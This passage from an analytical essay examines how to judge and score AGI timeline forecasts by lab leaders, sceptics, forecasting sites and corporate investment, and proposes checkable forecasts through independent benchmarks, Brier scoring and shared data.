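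The open forecasts will be hard to score too, because Amodei and his company gave several dates in early 2025 for roughly the same thing. At Davos in January he said it would take two to three years and not "a whole bunch longer", according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025). In Paris he said 2026 or 2027. On 6 March Anthropic told the White House late 2026 or early 2027, and four days later Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. These dates run from late 2026 to March 2029, so in 2028 admirers and critics could each choose the date that supports their view.

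Journalists can make a forecast sound even bolder than it was. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* said Altman's January 2025 essay predicted AGI in 2025, but he had given that year only for the first agents. Headlines about forecasts therefore deserve even less weight than the statements behind them.

### Forecasts by sceptics

The same standard applies to people who expect slower progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

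The likelihood ratio can also be used to compare forecasters. The optimistic quarter thought a solution by 2040 was 2.7 times as likely as the sceptical quarter did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would trust the optimists 2.7 times as much if a solution came by then. If none did, the ratio would favour the sceptics by a factor of 3.7. Redwood scored Amodei's coding forecast in a similar way and guessed that its own writer would have beaten him by a factor of just over two, though that writer had not published a full set of probabilities in advance.

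Gary Marcus told Newport that the language models behind AI agents would never deliver what their makers promised, because companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build digital employees. He was right about most office agents in 2025. But within a year of his essay, the best agent matched human professionals on about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Marcus's prediction already looks wrong for a good deal of paid work.

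Sceptics can be as vague as lab leaders. Sarma and colleagues report that in October 2024 Yann LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. That forecast would fit arrival in 2029 or in 2060 equally well.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users on accuracy, earn nothing from optimism, but they have moved a long way toward the labs' dates. Their median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

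Having nothing to gain doesn't make a forecaster well informed, either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. If a professor would say "twenty years" in any decade, that forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives us no evidence about when AGI will arrive. Similarly, if a surgeon recommends an operation to every patient, the recommendation gives us no evidence about whether a particular patient needs one.

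### Whether investment is independent evidence

A company's spending seems more trustworthy than its statements, because a company that builds data centres for AGI could lose a lot of money if AGI doesn't arrive. Sarma and colleagues treat this spending as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received about $500 million over a decade.

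But Sarma and colleagues warn against counting this money as independent confirmation. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. A firm may also invest because it would be ruined if a rival built AGI first, even if it thinks this unlikely. And a few very rich companies may have no other attractive use for so much money.

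The companies' spending is weaker evidence that general AI is near if they are copying one another. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is near, and one company's decision to spend would double her odds. If five companies decided independently, her odds would double five times and her estimate would rise to 89 percent. If four of them were only keeping up with the first, her odds would double once and her estimate would rise to 33 percent. Google's rush to respond to ChatGPT suggests that much of the spending is meant to keep up with rivals.

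A more basic problem is that AI can be very profitable without being general. Microsoft aimed for a return of about sevenfold on its early investment in OpenAI, and successful software companies have returned that much to their early investors without AGI. Companies would also build many of the same data centres just to serve customers of today's models. Their spending is therefore good evidence that they expect demand for AI to grow, but much weaker evidence that they expect AGI within a few years.

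Sarma and colleagues are not wholly independent of the labs. They disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of their first draft, which people then revised and checked.

### How labs could make their forecasts checkable

A useful forecast of general AI needs a definition that the forecaster can't change later. Sarma and colleagues describe one candidate, which divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. A lab leader could forecast a score by a certain date, and everyone could then check whether the forecast came true.

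An outside organisation, not the lab, would need to run the test, though, keeping the questions secret and doing the grading. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released.

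Stated probabilities would make exaggeration easier to detect. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An executive who believes that AGI by 2028 has a 50 percent chance, and says so, will score 0.25 either way. If he says 80 percent instead, he will score 0.04 if AGI arrives by then and 0.64 if it doesn't. Since he believes the two outcomes are equally likely, he should expect to score 0.34 on average. He therefore does best on average by saying what he believes. Amodei's "70 or 80 percent" is one of the few statements by a lab leader that someone could score this way.

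Outsiders can't score a single forecast about AGI until its date arrives. Redwood therefore asks for forecasts about the next three to twelve months, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up a lab's engineers. A few dozen of these would show whether a particular leader tends to predict progress too early, and by how much. Redwood was more worried that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted his miss than that he had been too bold. It feared that Anthropic would also be slow to admit its mistake if powerful AI didn't arrive by early 2027. A lab could reduce that worry by saying now which results would make it lengthen its timeline.

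Where a lab makes a claim also matters. Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards much more than Amodei's remarks on stage, because the cards have more safeguards against error. Anthropic's June 2026 figure for merged code came with an explanation of what it counted, which is close to what Redwood had asked for.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind a forecast. The labs own the most useful data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as records of code changes. Most of the public evidence comes from lab researchers who have reason to stress AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labs share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

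In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic had a reason to understate the model's abilities, since the opposite answer would have weakened its case that the risk was very low. A company can gain from describing its AI as powerful to investors and as limited in a safety report, so readers need to know who a statement was meant for before judging whether it goes against the company's interest.

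Labs have little reason to adopt any of this alone. A lab that published every missed forecast while its rivals published none would look like the worst forecaster in the industry. Redwood's writer worried that his criticism might discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who made them. Sarma and colleagues propose that the labs agree on common measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, either voluntarily or through an arrangement with governments, so that no company has to go first.
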